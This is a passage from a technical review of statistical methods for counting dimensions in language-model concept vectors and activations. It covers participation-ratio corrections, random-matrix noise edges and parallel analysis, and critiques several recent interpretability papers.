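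Chun and colleagues also compared the layers of the model using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The uncorrected PR was much too low, but it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. This is consistent with the formula. With 48 rows, true values of 50 and 100 would appear as about 24 and 32, so the order is preserved, but the larger value appears only about a third higher instead of twice as high. The corrected estimates accordingly showed finer differences between layers.

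In both versions the PR was highest in the middle layers, where Chakraborty and colleagues had found nearly one-dimensional activations. The results may disagree because Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, which excludes the giant first token described in the previous section.

### Are the concepts a sample?

The row correction estimates the PR of a population, assuming the rows are a random sample from it. That assumption is reasonable for sentences. For a list of concepts, whether to use the correction depends on whether the question is about those concepts or a wider population. The uncorrected PR is right for describing the eight reasoning personas of Herrmann and colleagues. A claim about personas in general would need the correction, and so would rest on the doubtful assumption that those eight are a random sample.

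Chun and colleagues also give a version for a finite population, such as a catalogue of 1,000 concepts where the researcher has vectors for only 200. The researcher has to supply the size of the catalogue. When the sample includes every row and column, this version reduces to the uncorrected PR.

Leaving out self-pairs makes little difference when the list is long and the PR is low. For the 1,036 concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, it raises the PR from 10.3 to 10.4.

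### Removing noise with two trials

More rows do not remove noise. In the running example, the corrected estimate converges to 76, but the PR of the signal alone is 1.6. Chun and colleagues deal with noise by measuring the same inputs and neurons twice.

Suppose a neuron's true response to an image is φ, and two trials record φ + e₁ and φ + e₂, where the errors are independent and average zero. Squaring the first recording gives φ² + 2φe₁ + e₁². The middle term averages zero, but the last averages the noise variance, so the square is too large by that amount on average. Multiplying the two recordings gives φ² + φe₁ + φe₂ + e₁e₂, and every term after φ² averages zero.

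The numerator and denominator of the PR are both averages of products of four entries. Chun and colleagues take the first and third entries from trial 1 and the second and fourth from trial 2, and leave out repeated indices as before. Errors common to both trials, such as a slow drift in the recording equipment, do not cancel.

In the denominator of their formula, the two entries from trial 1 share a row, so they must come from different columns, even when every neuron has been observed. If the columns coincide, the product contains the square of one noisy entry, and the noise correction fails. The errors in different columns must also be independent, which is doubtful for concept vectors because an odd text can shift many coordinates at once.

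### Two halves of the texts as two trials

The number of texts used to build each concept vector also matters, because vectors that are good enough for classification can still give a badly inflated dimension. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors built from eight stories per side rank a story about the concept above one about its opposite 81 to 93% of the time. Error makes up more than half of these vectors' squared length. If that error were independent and spread evenly over the coordinates, a collection with a true PR of 10 would appear to have a PR of about 45 to 63, compared with about 12 at 128 stories per side.

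Although Chun and colleagues do not discuss concept vectors, their idea carries over. Divide the texts for each concept at random into two halves, and compute a vector aᵢ for concept i from the first half and bᵢ from the second. These are the two trials. To avoid the problem of correlated coordinates, the four vectors can be paired differently:

PR = average of (aᵢ·bᵢ)(aⱼ·bⱼ) / average of (aᵢ·aⱼ)(bᵢ·bⱼ),

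where both averages run over pairs of different concepts. Each product uses each of the four vectors exactly once. If their errors are independent of one another and average zero, the errors drop out of both averages, even when one vector's errors are correlated across coordinates. (This form is for data with a known mean of zero. Otherwise the centring terms need the same treatment.)

Suppose the noise in the running example comes entirely from averaging over a limited number of texts. Each half then has a noise variance of 2 instead of 1, because it has half as many texts. The table shows the average value each calculation would give, ignoring the small bias of the ratio.

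| Calculation | PR |
|---|---|
| All texts, self-pairs included | 55 |
| All texts, different rows only | 76 |
| One half of the texts, different rows only | 214 |
| Both halves multiplied, different rows only | 1.6 |

The last value agrees with the PR of the noise-free signal. The analyst did not need to know the noise variance to obtain it.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used a closely related method on small language models trained from different random starting points. Each row of the matrix was a token's average activation over a number of contexts. Oskin pointed out that the error in these averages inflates the PR, and that it could also distort comparisons between models, because the variation between contexts that causes it differed by a factor of 700 across them. Oskin therefore split the contexts into two halves and computed the PR from the covariance between them.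 This changed the PR by less than 1 for every model, and the well-trained models had PRs of around 100, so the noise was evidently harmless in this case.

However, Oskin's method includes self-pairs. The noise averages to zero in the covariance between halves, but not in the square of that covariance, which the PR also uses. On the running example, the method would give about 0.9, which is impossible for a genuine covariance matrix. Estimating the PR from noisy concept vectors therefore requires both multiplying across halves and leaving out self-pairs.

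Splitting the texts removes only errors that differ between the halves. In the collection of Scherbakov and colleagues, the Mandarin stories shift the concept vectors by 9 to 12% of their length relative to the other languages. A random split puts Mandarin stories in both halves, so the shift is counted as signal. Splitting by language or by the model that wrote the stories would be a stricter test, because each half would have different systematic errors. Concepts also should not share texts. If several concepts are contrasted with the same neutral passages, their vectors share errors that leaving out self-pairs does not remove.

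### An inert subspace inferred from 200 prompts

A small number of rows can also make most of a network's activation space look unused. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activations to change its output, for example to make it more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot reveal a unique steering vector. If some directions don't affect the output, adding any of them to a steering vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

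To estimate the number of such directions, they collected activations for 200 prompts in two models, computed the covariance matrix at three layers, and counted the singular values above 0.01. They called this count the effective rank and treated the remaining directions as inert. The table compares the inert fractions they reported with the values their formula gives, (d − rank)/d.

| Model and width | Depth of layer | Effective rank | Printed fraction | Fraction from the formula | Minimum with 200 rows |
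|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 | 1/4 | 57 | 0.943 | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| | 1/2 | 59 | 0.941 | 0.986 | 0.951 |
| | 3/4 | 63 | 0.937 | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 | 1/4 | 139 | 0.861 | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| | 1/2 | 127 | 0.873 | 0.938 | 0.902 |
| | 3/4 | 116 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.902 |

All six printed fractions equal 1 − rank/1000, as if both models had 1,000 coordinates. Elsewhere, Venkatesh and Kurapath subtract the ranks from the correct widths, which gives 4,039 and 1,909 inert directions. The error makes the inert subspace look smaller than their method implies, so correcting it would seem to strengthen their claim.

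The last column of the table shows the more serious problem. Their set-up takes one activation vector per prompt, so 200 prompts give a covariance matrix of rank 200 at most (199 after centring). At least 95% of the directions in Llama would therefore look inert even if the model used all of them. The same happens in the running example. Its 200 non-zero eigenvalues all exceed 0.01, so the method would classify 600 of the 800 directions as inert, although the population variance is at least 1 in every direction.

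The reported ranks are below this limit, so the cut-off also matters. With a fixed cut-off of 0.01, the count depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix by 100 and can raise the count, even if the next layer compensates and the output stays the same. In their proof, Venkatesh and Kurapath instead define the cut-off as a fraction of the largest singular value, such as 0.01. Rescaling does not change that count, but a single very large activation could raise the cut-off and exclude many ordinary directions. The prompts used to extract the steering vectors came from templates for five traits. If the 200 prompts used for the count came from a similarly narrow set, they would also vary in fewer ways than text in general. Repeating the count with 400, 800 and 1,600 varied prompts would show whether it levels off.

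Even a count that levelled off would not show how many directions affect the output, because a direction along which activations rarely vary can still change the output when activations are pushed along it. The argument about steering concerns the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in activations affect the output scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether its null space matches the one they estimated, and their measurements suggest that it does not. When they added a vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector, the output scores moved 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as they had with the steering vector. The effect should have been much smaller if the added vector had lain almost entirely in a subspace that doesn't affect the output.

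## Which eigenvalues exceed what noise alone would produce?

The participation ratio describes how evenly the variance spreads, whatever its source. To count the real directions, we need to know how large the eigenvalues would be if the concept vectors contained only noise. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives an exact answer when the noise is simple enough.

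### Why pure noise has unequal eigenvalues

Suppose the running example had no signal, so that all 160,000 entries of X were independent noise with variance 1. The true variance would be 1 in every direction, and the 800 sample eigenvalues would sum to about 800. With 200 rows, only 200 of them can be non-zero, so those 200 would average about 4.

If the 200 rows were exactly at right angles and equally long, these eigenvalues would all equal 4. Random rows are only nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.035 between any two, and there are 19,900 pairs. Principal component analysis finds the direction the rows share most, so it adds up these accidental alignments. The largest eigenvalue is therefore near 9, and the smallest non-zero one is near 1.

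The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the whole pattern. As *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) states it, the entries must be independent and identically distributed, with mean 0, variance σ² and a finite fourth moment, and n and d must grow with their ratio approaching a constant c. The non-zero eigenvalues of X'X/n then fill the interval between

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²,

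with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ). For c above 1, this density accounts for a fraction 1/c of the eigenvalues and the rest are zero. The upper limit λ₊ is the noise edge. With c = 4 and σ² = 1, the limits are 1 and 9. With 80,000 rows instead of 200, c would be 0.01 and the eigenvalues would lie between 0.81 and 1.21, much closer to the true value.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Dobriban and Owen (2019) point out in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that theory developed for Gaussian data has worked very well on genetic data whose entries are all 0, 1 or 2.

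### When a real direction stands out

Now give one direction u some signal, so that its variance is 1 + θ while all the others keep variance 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, derives where the corresponding sample eigenvalue λ appears. The sample covariance matrix has the same eigenvalues as Z(I + θuu'), where Z is the sample covariance of pure noise. Writing out the eigenvalue equation and taking its component along u leads, for large matrices, to

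average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/θ,

where the average runs over all d eigenvalues λᵢ of Z. It is an equal-weighted average because u has no special relation to the noise, so each noise eigenvector has about the same squared overlap with u, 1/d.

The left side of the equation equals 1/√c at the noise edge and falls as λ increases beyond it. The equation therefore has a solution beyond the edge only if θ is greater than √c. In the running example, the left side is 0.5 at the edge of 9, so the excess variance θ must be greater than 2. At λ = 10.8 the left side has fallen to 0.2, or 1/5, so a direction with an excess variance of 5 produces an eigenvalue there.

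In terms of the total variance ℓ = 1 + θ, the detection threshold is 1 + √c, or σ²(1 + √c) for general noise. This sudden change is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. A detectable spike appears at

λ = ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

The table applies this to the five directions. The last column uses the usual large-sample formula for the standard deviation, ℓ√(2/n)·√(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²), which is rough for spikes close to the threshold.

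| True variance | Predicted sample eigenvalue | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104.0 | 10 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 0.55 |
| 3.5 | 9.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | hidden between 1 and 9 | – |

A direction can be detected even if its true variance is below the edge of 9, because noise inflates its sample eigenvalue too. The true variance only has to exceed the threshold of 3, which is well inside the range of the noise eigenvalues. The same inflation makes the eigenvalues above the edge larger than the true variances, by 4% for the strongest direction but by 80% for the third. Solving the position formula for the true variance ℓ corrects this on average.

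The total variance ℓ is easily confused with the excess θ. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) defines θ as the variance added to the noise but gives the threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √c), which is the condition for ℓ. Applying this condition to θ in the running example would require a total variance of 4 and wrongly put the fourth direction below the threshold.

### How much the largest noise eigenvalue varies

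The edge is a limit for infinitely large matrices. In a finite one, the largest noise eigenvalue varies from sample to sample according to the Tracy–Widom distribution, a skewed curve with most of its mass slightly below the edge. Dobriban and Owen give the scale of the variation for white noise, meaning independent noise with the same variance in every direction:

τ = n^(−1/2) · (1 + √(d/n)) · (n^(−1/2) + d^(−1/2))^(1/3).

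This is 0.10 for the running example. The largest noise eigenvalue averages about 8.86 and exceeds 9.08 in 5% of samples, so 9.08 is a sensible cut-off for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The first three directions are well above it. The fourth has a predicted position of 9.1 and a standard deviation of around 0.2, so the analyst has a roughly even chance of finding it. If two researchers drew separate samples from this population and applied the same correct test, one could easily report three dimensions and the other four.

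### Detecting a direction and reconstructing the data

A different threshold answers a different question. In 2014 Matan Gavish and David Donoho worked out which components to keep if the aim is to reconstruct the noise-free matrix with the smallest squared error. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Auto Tensor Singular Value Thresholding*, extend the method to arrays with more than two axes. For a square n × n matrix, it keeps singular values above (4/√3)√n·σ, or about 2.31√n·σ, while those of pure noise reach about 2√n·σ. For other shapes, let β be the shorter side divided by the longer. The threshold is then σ times the square root of the longer side times

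√(2(β + 1) + 8β / ((β + 1) + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

With β = 1/4, this factor is 1.758, so the threshold is a singular value of 49.7, or an eigenvalue of 12.4 after squaring and dividing by n. Only the first two directions exceed this threshold.

The third direction's eigenvalue is well above the noise edge, but including the direction would make the reconstruction worse. Leaving it out adds an average squared error of 5 per concept vector, which is its signal variance. Keeping it adds 7.4, because the estimated direction is inaccurate and the concepts' positions along it are noisy. Keeping the second direction reduces the error from 19 to 5.6. A direction improves the reconstruction only if its true variance is above about 7.8, while a true variance above 3 is enough to detect it.

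The Gavish–Donoho threshold either keeps a component at full size or drops it. Shrinking the third component to the best size would reduce its error to about 3.4, so it contains usable information. If two components pass the threshold, a paper can report that two are worth keeping at full size, but not that only two dimensions exist.

### Estimating the noise variance

Every threshold so far is proportional to σ², which analysts must estimate from real data. The simplest estimate is the average variance per coordinate, which is 926.5/800 = 1.16 in the running example. This is too high because it counts the signal as noise. Removing the three largest eigenvalues and averaging again gives about 0.99, which is slightly too low because those eigenvalues include some noise.

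When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho's method estimates it from the median singular value, which a few strong directions barely affect. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the median non-zero eigenvalue of pure noise with c = 4 and variance 1 is 3.66. Dividing the observed median eigenvalue by 3.66 gives an estimate within a few per cent of the true noise variance here.

Small errors in the assumed variance matter because many noise eigenvalues lie just below the edge. The next table shows the effect of assuming the wrong variance, calculated from the predicted positions of the signal eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur density for the rest.

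| Assumed noise variance | Supposed edge | Signal eigenvalues above it | Noise eigenvalues above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.2 | 4 | about 17 |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 4 | about 6 |
| 1.00 | 9.0 | 4 | usually 0 |
| 1.16 | 10.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 11.3 | 2 | 0 |

An error of 20 or 25% changes the count from 4 to 21 or 2. Underestimating the noise does more damage than overestimating it.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. It applies the edge to a network's weights, the learned numbers that multiply the activations. It estimates the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. On the law's scale, 1 + γ is the midpoint between the two edges, but the median is lower because the density is skewed. For a square matrix, the midpoint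 is 2 and the median is about 0.65, so the estimate is about a third of the true variance. With the usual edge formula, about 31% of the eigenvalues of a square matrix of pure noise would then count as outliers. The error is small for long, thin matrices. The paper warns that its split is a proxy and does not prove that everything below the threshold is noise, but the components above the threshold need a similar warning.

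### Correlated coordinates

So far the noise has had the same variance in every direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* lists unequal noise among its reasons for calling a simple count of eigenvalues beyond the edge "often too simplistic". Jeannin, Vallet and colleagues (2026), in *A new approach for estimating the number of spikes*, review the theory for this case. Suppose the noise has variances t₁, t₂, … along its own principal directions. A detectable spike with variance ℓ then appears at

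φ(ℓ) = ℓ(1 + c · average of tᵢ/(ℓ − tᵢ)).

If every tᵢ is 1, this is the earlier position formula. As ℓ decreases towards the noise variances, φ falls to a minimum and then rises. At that minimum, ℓ is the detection threshold and φ is the noise edge.

Suppose the noise in the running example had variance 0.5 in 720 directions and 5.5 in the other 80. The average variance would still be 1, but the edge would move from 9 to 16.6 and the detection threshold from 3 to 9. An analyst using the white-noise edge would count noise eigenvalues between 9 and 16.6 as signal.

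Activations are at least this uneven. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) collected the vectors a Llama layer adds to the activations at 4,096 tokens, and found that they cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between vectors from neighbouring layers at different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in that many dimensions. The study therefore compared its cut-off of −0.1 with the measured cosines, and found it was about three standard deviations from their mean. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 components held 40 to 90% of the variance in six models with around 5,000 coordinates. They would hold 0.6% if the variances were equal and there were plenty of rows.

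For a rough calculation, suppose 4,096 token vectors have their variance spread equally over 800 of 4,096 dimensions and have no other structure. If the variance averages 1 across all 4,096 dimensions, the white-noise edge is 4, but the eigenvalues reach 10.6 and about 500 of them exceed 4. Nobody believed that the coordinates of raw activations were independent with equal variance, and an eigenvalue above this edge proves only that they are not.

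Jeannin and colleagues stress that the correct edge depends on the noise covariance, which cannot be observed directly. They set aside a guessed number of the largest eigenvalues, use the rest to estimate averages of powers of the noise variances, and calculate the edge from those. The count converges to the right number as the matrices grow, even if the guess was too low. The method assumes that the noise is either uncorrelated between coordinates or has correlations that depend only on how far apart two coordinates are in a fixed order. The second assumption suits a row of radar sensors but not an activation vector, because its coordinates have no meaningful order.

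Another solution is to measure the noise in the concept vectors. As in the previous section, let a and b be versions of a concept vector built from two random halves of the texts. The full vector is (a + b)/2. The concept cancels in the half-difference (a − b)/2, but if the two halves have independent errors of equal size, the error has the same covariance as in the full vector. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of half-differences therefore estimates the edge, including the effect of correlated coordinates. This estimate misses errors common to both halves.

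### Extreme values and repeated words

A single extreme entry can also produce an eigenvalue above the edge. An entry of size a in an otherwise pure-noise matrix acts like a direction with excess variance a²/n, so it stands out if a²/n is greater than √c, which means a is greater than (nd)^(1/4). In the running example this is 20 noise standard deviations. This is also why the edge holds only if the entries have a finite fourth moment. Without one, the largest of nd random entries would keep exceeding (nd)^(1/4) as the matrix grew. The massive activations of language models are far larger than this threshold. An eigenvalue that comes from one of them is not a sampling accident, but it may reflect one unusual token rather than a pattern across concepts.

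Rows can also depend on one another. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) analyses vectors made by averaging the embeddings of a text's tokens, where an embedding is the fixed vector a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The paper models each embedding as plus or minus a signal vector, plus random noise. Because the vocabulary is finite, the same noisy embeddings recur across texts, so collecting more texts does not average their noise away.

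This changes the law in two ways. First, the noise eigenvalues spread further. If the number of texts, the vocabulary size and the number of coordinates are all equal, Seddik's formula puts the edge at 6.75 times the noise variance of the averaged vectors, compared with 4 times for independent rows. Second, there are two detection thresholds. Even with unlimited texts, the signal-to-noise ratio must exceed δ + √δ, where δ is the number of coordinates divided by the vocabulary size. For 4,096 coordinates, this threshold is 0.21 with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens but 2 if the texts use only 4,096 different tokens. The second threshold depends on the number of texts.

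Real activations change with context, so these figures do not transfer directly. The problem is still relevant to concept vectors because researchers often build them from templates or short stories with a limited vocabulary. If the same words recur across many concepts, an eigenvalue above the white-noise edge may come from those words.

### Spectra with no noise floor

The spike model assumes a few strong directions and a flat floor of noise, but activations often have no such floor. *PRAC* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, examined a layer of a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model and found a few dominant singular values followed by a long, slowly decaying tail. Discarding the tail slows training considerably, which suggests that it contains information the network needs.

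Language is one source of such tails, because word frequencies follow a power law in which a few words are very common and most are rare. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar decay for the eigenvalues of the embedding covariance. It defines the noise level as the average of the eigenvalues left after removing the first r. This simplifies the mathematics, but the level depends on r, so it is not a measurement of error.

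When signal variances follow a power law, the number of eigenvalues above the noise edge keeps growing as rows are added, so it depends as much on the sample size as on the data. Suppose 800 directions have signal variances of 100/m^1.1 for the m-th direction (100, 47, 30 and so on), on top of noise with variance 1. By the detection threshold, which is an approximation here, about 35 directions are detectable with 200 rows, 100 with 2,000 and 280 with 20,000.

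Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, proposes a different null model (the description of data without the structure of interest). Each observed coordinate is a random mixture of hidden features, with optional white noise, and the mth feature's variance falls as m^(−α). Fleig derives the density of the resulting sample eigenvalues, along with the positions and fluctuations of the isolated ones at the top, and checks the theory against simulations. These isolated eigenvalues appear even when the data have no structure beyond the power law. An eigenvalue that differs from the prediction by more than its expected fluctuation would then show additional structure, which is more interesting in activations than structure beyond white noise. The analyst still has to choose or estimate the exponent and noise level, and fitting them to the same spectrum could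 absorb some of the structure into the null model.

### Comparing activations with the edge

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used the noise edge to check how much their probes leave out. They gave two-digit addition and multiplication problems to GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, and recorded the activation at the equals sign. For each of 108 concepts, such as the carry or the last digit of the answer, they found the subspace in which the average activation varies with the concept's value. They then removed that subspace and compared the largest eigenvalue of the remaining activations with the noise edge, using the average remaining variance as σ².

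| Model | Addition: mean ratio to edge | Addition: highest ratio | Multiplication: mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 27.4 | 8.9 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 14.1 | 10.8 |

Kumar and colleagues rely on the edge only when c is below 0.7. They therefore draw no conclusion from multiplication, where the models answered fewer than 3,000 usable problems correctly. This cutoff is stricter than it needs to be for the law to hold, since the law also covers c above 1. Unequal variances are a more serious problem, and they affect both tasks.

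For addition, they conclude only that the activations contain structure that the probe for one concept does not use. This is surely right, because removing the last digit of one number leaves the other number in place. The ratios do not measure how many other concepts there are, and a direction with a high ratio can still hold a small share of the variance. In Llama, c is about 0.41, so the edge is 2.7 times the average variance. By their definitions, a ratio of 7.8 corresponds to a direction with 21 times the average variance, or about 0.5% of the total over 4,096 dimensions.

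Ettori uses the edge to choose which directions to remove from a network. The method, RMT-KD, collects activations from one layer, keeps the directions with eigenvalues above the edge, and retrains the smaller network to match the larger one's outputs before moving to the next layer. In BERT-base, an older language model, this removed 81% of the parameters, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. In *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), Ettori says the eigenvalues above the edge carry "causal information".

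The results support only the weaker claim that the retained directions are enough for these tasks after retraining. Variance alone cannot show that a direction affects the output, and retraining could rebuild information that the projection removed. The edge is also adjustable, because Ettori sets the noise variance from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Ettori finds that quantiles around the median give the best balance of size and accuracy, while higher ones remove too much. A test of the edge itself would choose the same number of directions in another way, apply the same retraining, and compare the results.

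Ettori's other method, EigenTrack, tries to detect hallucinations in language models. It follows the spectrum of activations over a sliding window of about 30 tokens and passes several summaries of it, including the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, to a small classifier. On Llama models, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a sound one 84 to 89% of the time. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes noise poorly in this window. But changes in the distance from it can still help predict hallucinations, even if the baseline is wrong.

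### What remains below the threshold

The number of eigenvalues above a correct edge is a lower limit on the number of real directions. For example, the fifth direction of the running example has twice the variance of noise, but principal component analysis cannot detect it from 200 rows.

The smallest detectable signal variance is σ²√(d/n). For n = 200 concept vectors in a network with d = 4,096 coordinates, c = d/n is 20.5 and the noise edge is 30.5σ². To be detectable, a direction needs a signal variance above 4.5σ², or a total variance above 5.5σ² including noise. For an even chance of passing the 95% Tracy–Widom cut-off, it needs a signal variance of about 5.4σ². The detection threshold for signal variance rises to 9.1σ² with 50 concepts and falls to 1.4σ² with 2,000.

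If the noise comes from averaging over a limited number of texts, doubling the texts per concept halves σ² and therefore the smallest detectable signal. Doubling the number of concepts lowers the smallest detectable signal by only 29%.

Principal component analysis can miss a direction that would be easy to detect if it were chosen in advance. The threshold in the running example is as high as 3 because the analysis searches all 800 dimensions at once. If a direction fixed in advance contains only noise, the sample variance along it has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The sample variance along u₅ would be about 2, ten standard deviations above the noise value of 1. Researchers can test a direction this way when an independent source, such as human ratings of emotion words or concept vectors from other texts, suggests it before they examine the data.

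## How do parallel analysis and other factor-retention rules choose a number?

The noise edge is calculated from a formula, and it is accurate only if the noise variance used in the formula is accurate. Psychologists faced the same problem of how many dimensions to keep decades before random matrix theory supplied that formula. In 1904 Charles Spearman argued that a single ability explained why students' test scores were correlated, and later psychologists needed a way to decide when one factor was not enough. They devised rules for questionnaire data, where each row is a person and each column an item. Researchers now apply the same rules to text embeddings and to the behaviour of language models.

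### The Kaiser rule and the scree test

The Kaiser rule, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, keeps every component of the correlation matrix with an eigenvalue above 1. The correlation matrix is the covariance matrix of the data after rescaling every column to variance 1. Each column then contributes 1 to the total variance, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 holds less variance than a single column.

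When there are few rows, noise alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, and the rule doesn't correct for this. In the running example, the non-zero eigenvalues of the correlation matrix average 4, and about 197 of the 200 exceed 1. If an analyst instead treats the concepts as the variables and uses the 200 × 200 matrix of cosines between them, the average eigenvalue is 1, but the rule still keeps about 70.

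In Raymond Cattell's scree test (1966), the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and looks by eye for the elbow, where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. In the running example, the predicted eigenvalues begin 104, 24.2, 10.8, 9.1, 8.8 and then decline gradually to 1. One person might see the elbow after the first eigenvalue, and another after the second or third.

### Parallel analysis

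John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct the Kaiser rule for sampling error. It has four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the data and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate many matrices of independent random numbers with the same number of rows and columns and the same column variances, and compute their eigenvalues.
3. Average the largest eigenvalue over the random matrices, then the second largest, and so on.
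4. Compare the first eigenvalue of the data with the first average, the second with the second, and stop at the first failure. The number of successes is the number of components.

In 1992 Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu replaced the random numbers with shuffled data. In their version, step 2 shuffles the values in each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its values, but the relations between coordinates disappear.

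The toy table of joy, grief, surprise and calm is small enough that we can check every shuffle. Its centred columns are (3, −3, 1, −1) and (3, −3, −1, 1), and its leading eigenvalue is 9. The second column can be arranged in 24 ways, and eight of them give a leading eigenvalue of 9 or more. With only four concepts, a component that holds 90% of the variance is therefore weak evidence that the coordinates are related.

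Shuffling does not change a column's average, so the analyst has to centre the data first. Without centring, in the version of the running example with an offset of 3.5 in every coordinate, the leading eigenvalue would be about 9,800 in both the data and every shuffled copy, and the procedure would usually retain no dimensions.

The choice of percentile sets the false-alarm rate. On data without any signal, the first eigenvalue exceeds Horn's average almost half the time. Most later users require it to exceed the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues, which lowers the rate to 5%. Dobriban and Owen's default is equivalent but takes less computation. It shuffles the data 19 times and requires the original eigenvalue to exceed those from all 19 shuffled copies, which happens by chance one time in 20 when the data are pure noise.

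Parallel analysis was consistently accurate on simulated data in William Zwick and Wayne Velicer's 1986 comparison of five methods, which Dobriban and Owen cite. About 65% of its errors were overestimates.

### Components and common factors

Psychologists usually want common factors, which are not quite the same as principal components. Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, writes the common-factor model as

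xᵢⱼ = Σₖ ηᵢₖλⱼₖ + εᵢⱼ.

For a concept matrix, xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of concept i, ηᵢₖ is the concept's position on factor k, and λⱼₖ is the weight of that factor in coordinate j. The last term is noise specific to coordinate j, and its variance can differ between coordinates. A factor must therefore account for how coordinates vary together, whereas a principal component only needs a large variance.

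Suppose one noise coordinate of the running example is multiplied by 30. It becomes the leading principal component, with a variance of 900, but it is not a common factor because it is unrelated to the other coordinates. Parallel analysis does not count it as signal, since the shuffled copies contain the same coordinate and have the same large first eigenvalue. But the procedure stops at its first test about 95% of the time and never reaches the real directions. This is a practical concern for language models because they have massive activations. Standardising the coordinates beforehand prevents the problem.

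### When shuffling finds the right number

Parallel analysis had no theoretical justification until Dobriban supplied one, modeling the data matrix as the sum of a low-rank signal and a noise matrix. Shuffling the entries within each column leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, because its entries were already independent. It also scrambles the signal into something that resembles noise, with a much smaller largest singular value. The shuffled matrix therefore has almost the same noise edge as the original.

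Dobriban calls a factor perceptible if its singular value in the data exceeds the size of the noise by some fixed margin as the matrix grows. The theorem states that parallel analysis selects every perceptible factor, and none that is below the noise by a fixed margin, with a probability that approaches 1. It needs four main conditions:

- The number of factors stays fixed.
- The noise is independent between coordinates.
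- The number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of rows, or faster.
- Each factor affects many coordinates, and its variance grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rows.

Concept matrices usually have more coordinates than rows, so they usually meet the third condition. The second is doubtful for activations. The condition that factors affect many coordinates also matters. If each of the five signal directions in the running example coincided with a single coordinate, shuffling would not change the distribution of the data, and parallel analysis would find no factors. This is correct by the definition of a common factor, but an analyst looking for high-variance directions would miss all five.

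The theorem does not cover factors close to the noise edge, such as the fourth direction of the running example.

### Why the tests after the first are different

Saccenti and Timmerman (2016) show in *Considering Horn's Parallel Analysis from a Random Matrix Theory Point of View* that, for the first component, parallel analysis is equivalent to a test based on the Tracy–Widom distribution. They discourage using parallel analysis for later components, because comparing the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalue of random data is not equivalent to such a test.

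In the running example, suppose the data contain one real direction and the random matrices have exactly the right noise variance. After the real direction passes, the next eigenvalue is the largest one that the noise produced. Horn's procedure compares it with the 95th percentile of the second-largest eigenvalue of pure noise, which is about 8.8. The largest noise eigenvalue averages nearly 8.9, so it passes about half the time instead of 5%.

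In practice the random matrices have the wrong noise variance because their column variances include the signal, which makes the later tests stricter. The two errors partly cancel, and how much they cancel depends on how strong the earlier components are. That may be why Saccenti and Timmerman found parallel analysis unpredictable for later components in simulations, while a Tracy–Widom test adapted to later components performed consistently. Neither procedure was reliable when they simulated a mix of major and minor common factors.

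### How a strong direction hides weaker ones

The extra variance in the shuffled data can make parallel analysis miss real directions. If the signal directions of the running example are spread evenly over the 800 coordinates, the shuffled copies behave like pure noise with a variance of 1.16, the overestimate from the previous section. Their edge is then 10.4 instead of 9, so parallel analysis finds three directions and misses the fourth.

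If the strongest direction had a variance of 1,000 instead of 100, the average variance per coordinate would be 2.28 and the edge would rise to about 20.5. The third direction would no longer be counted, even though it had not changed. Once the strongest variance passed about 1,300, the second direction would usually not be counted either. Dobriban calls this effect shadowing. Dobriban and Owen note that many real data sets contain one giant factor, such as overall ability in educational tests, and that analysts usually know about it already and are looking for the smaller ones. In concept sets, a component shared by every vector can have the same effect.

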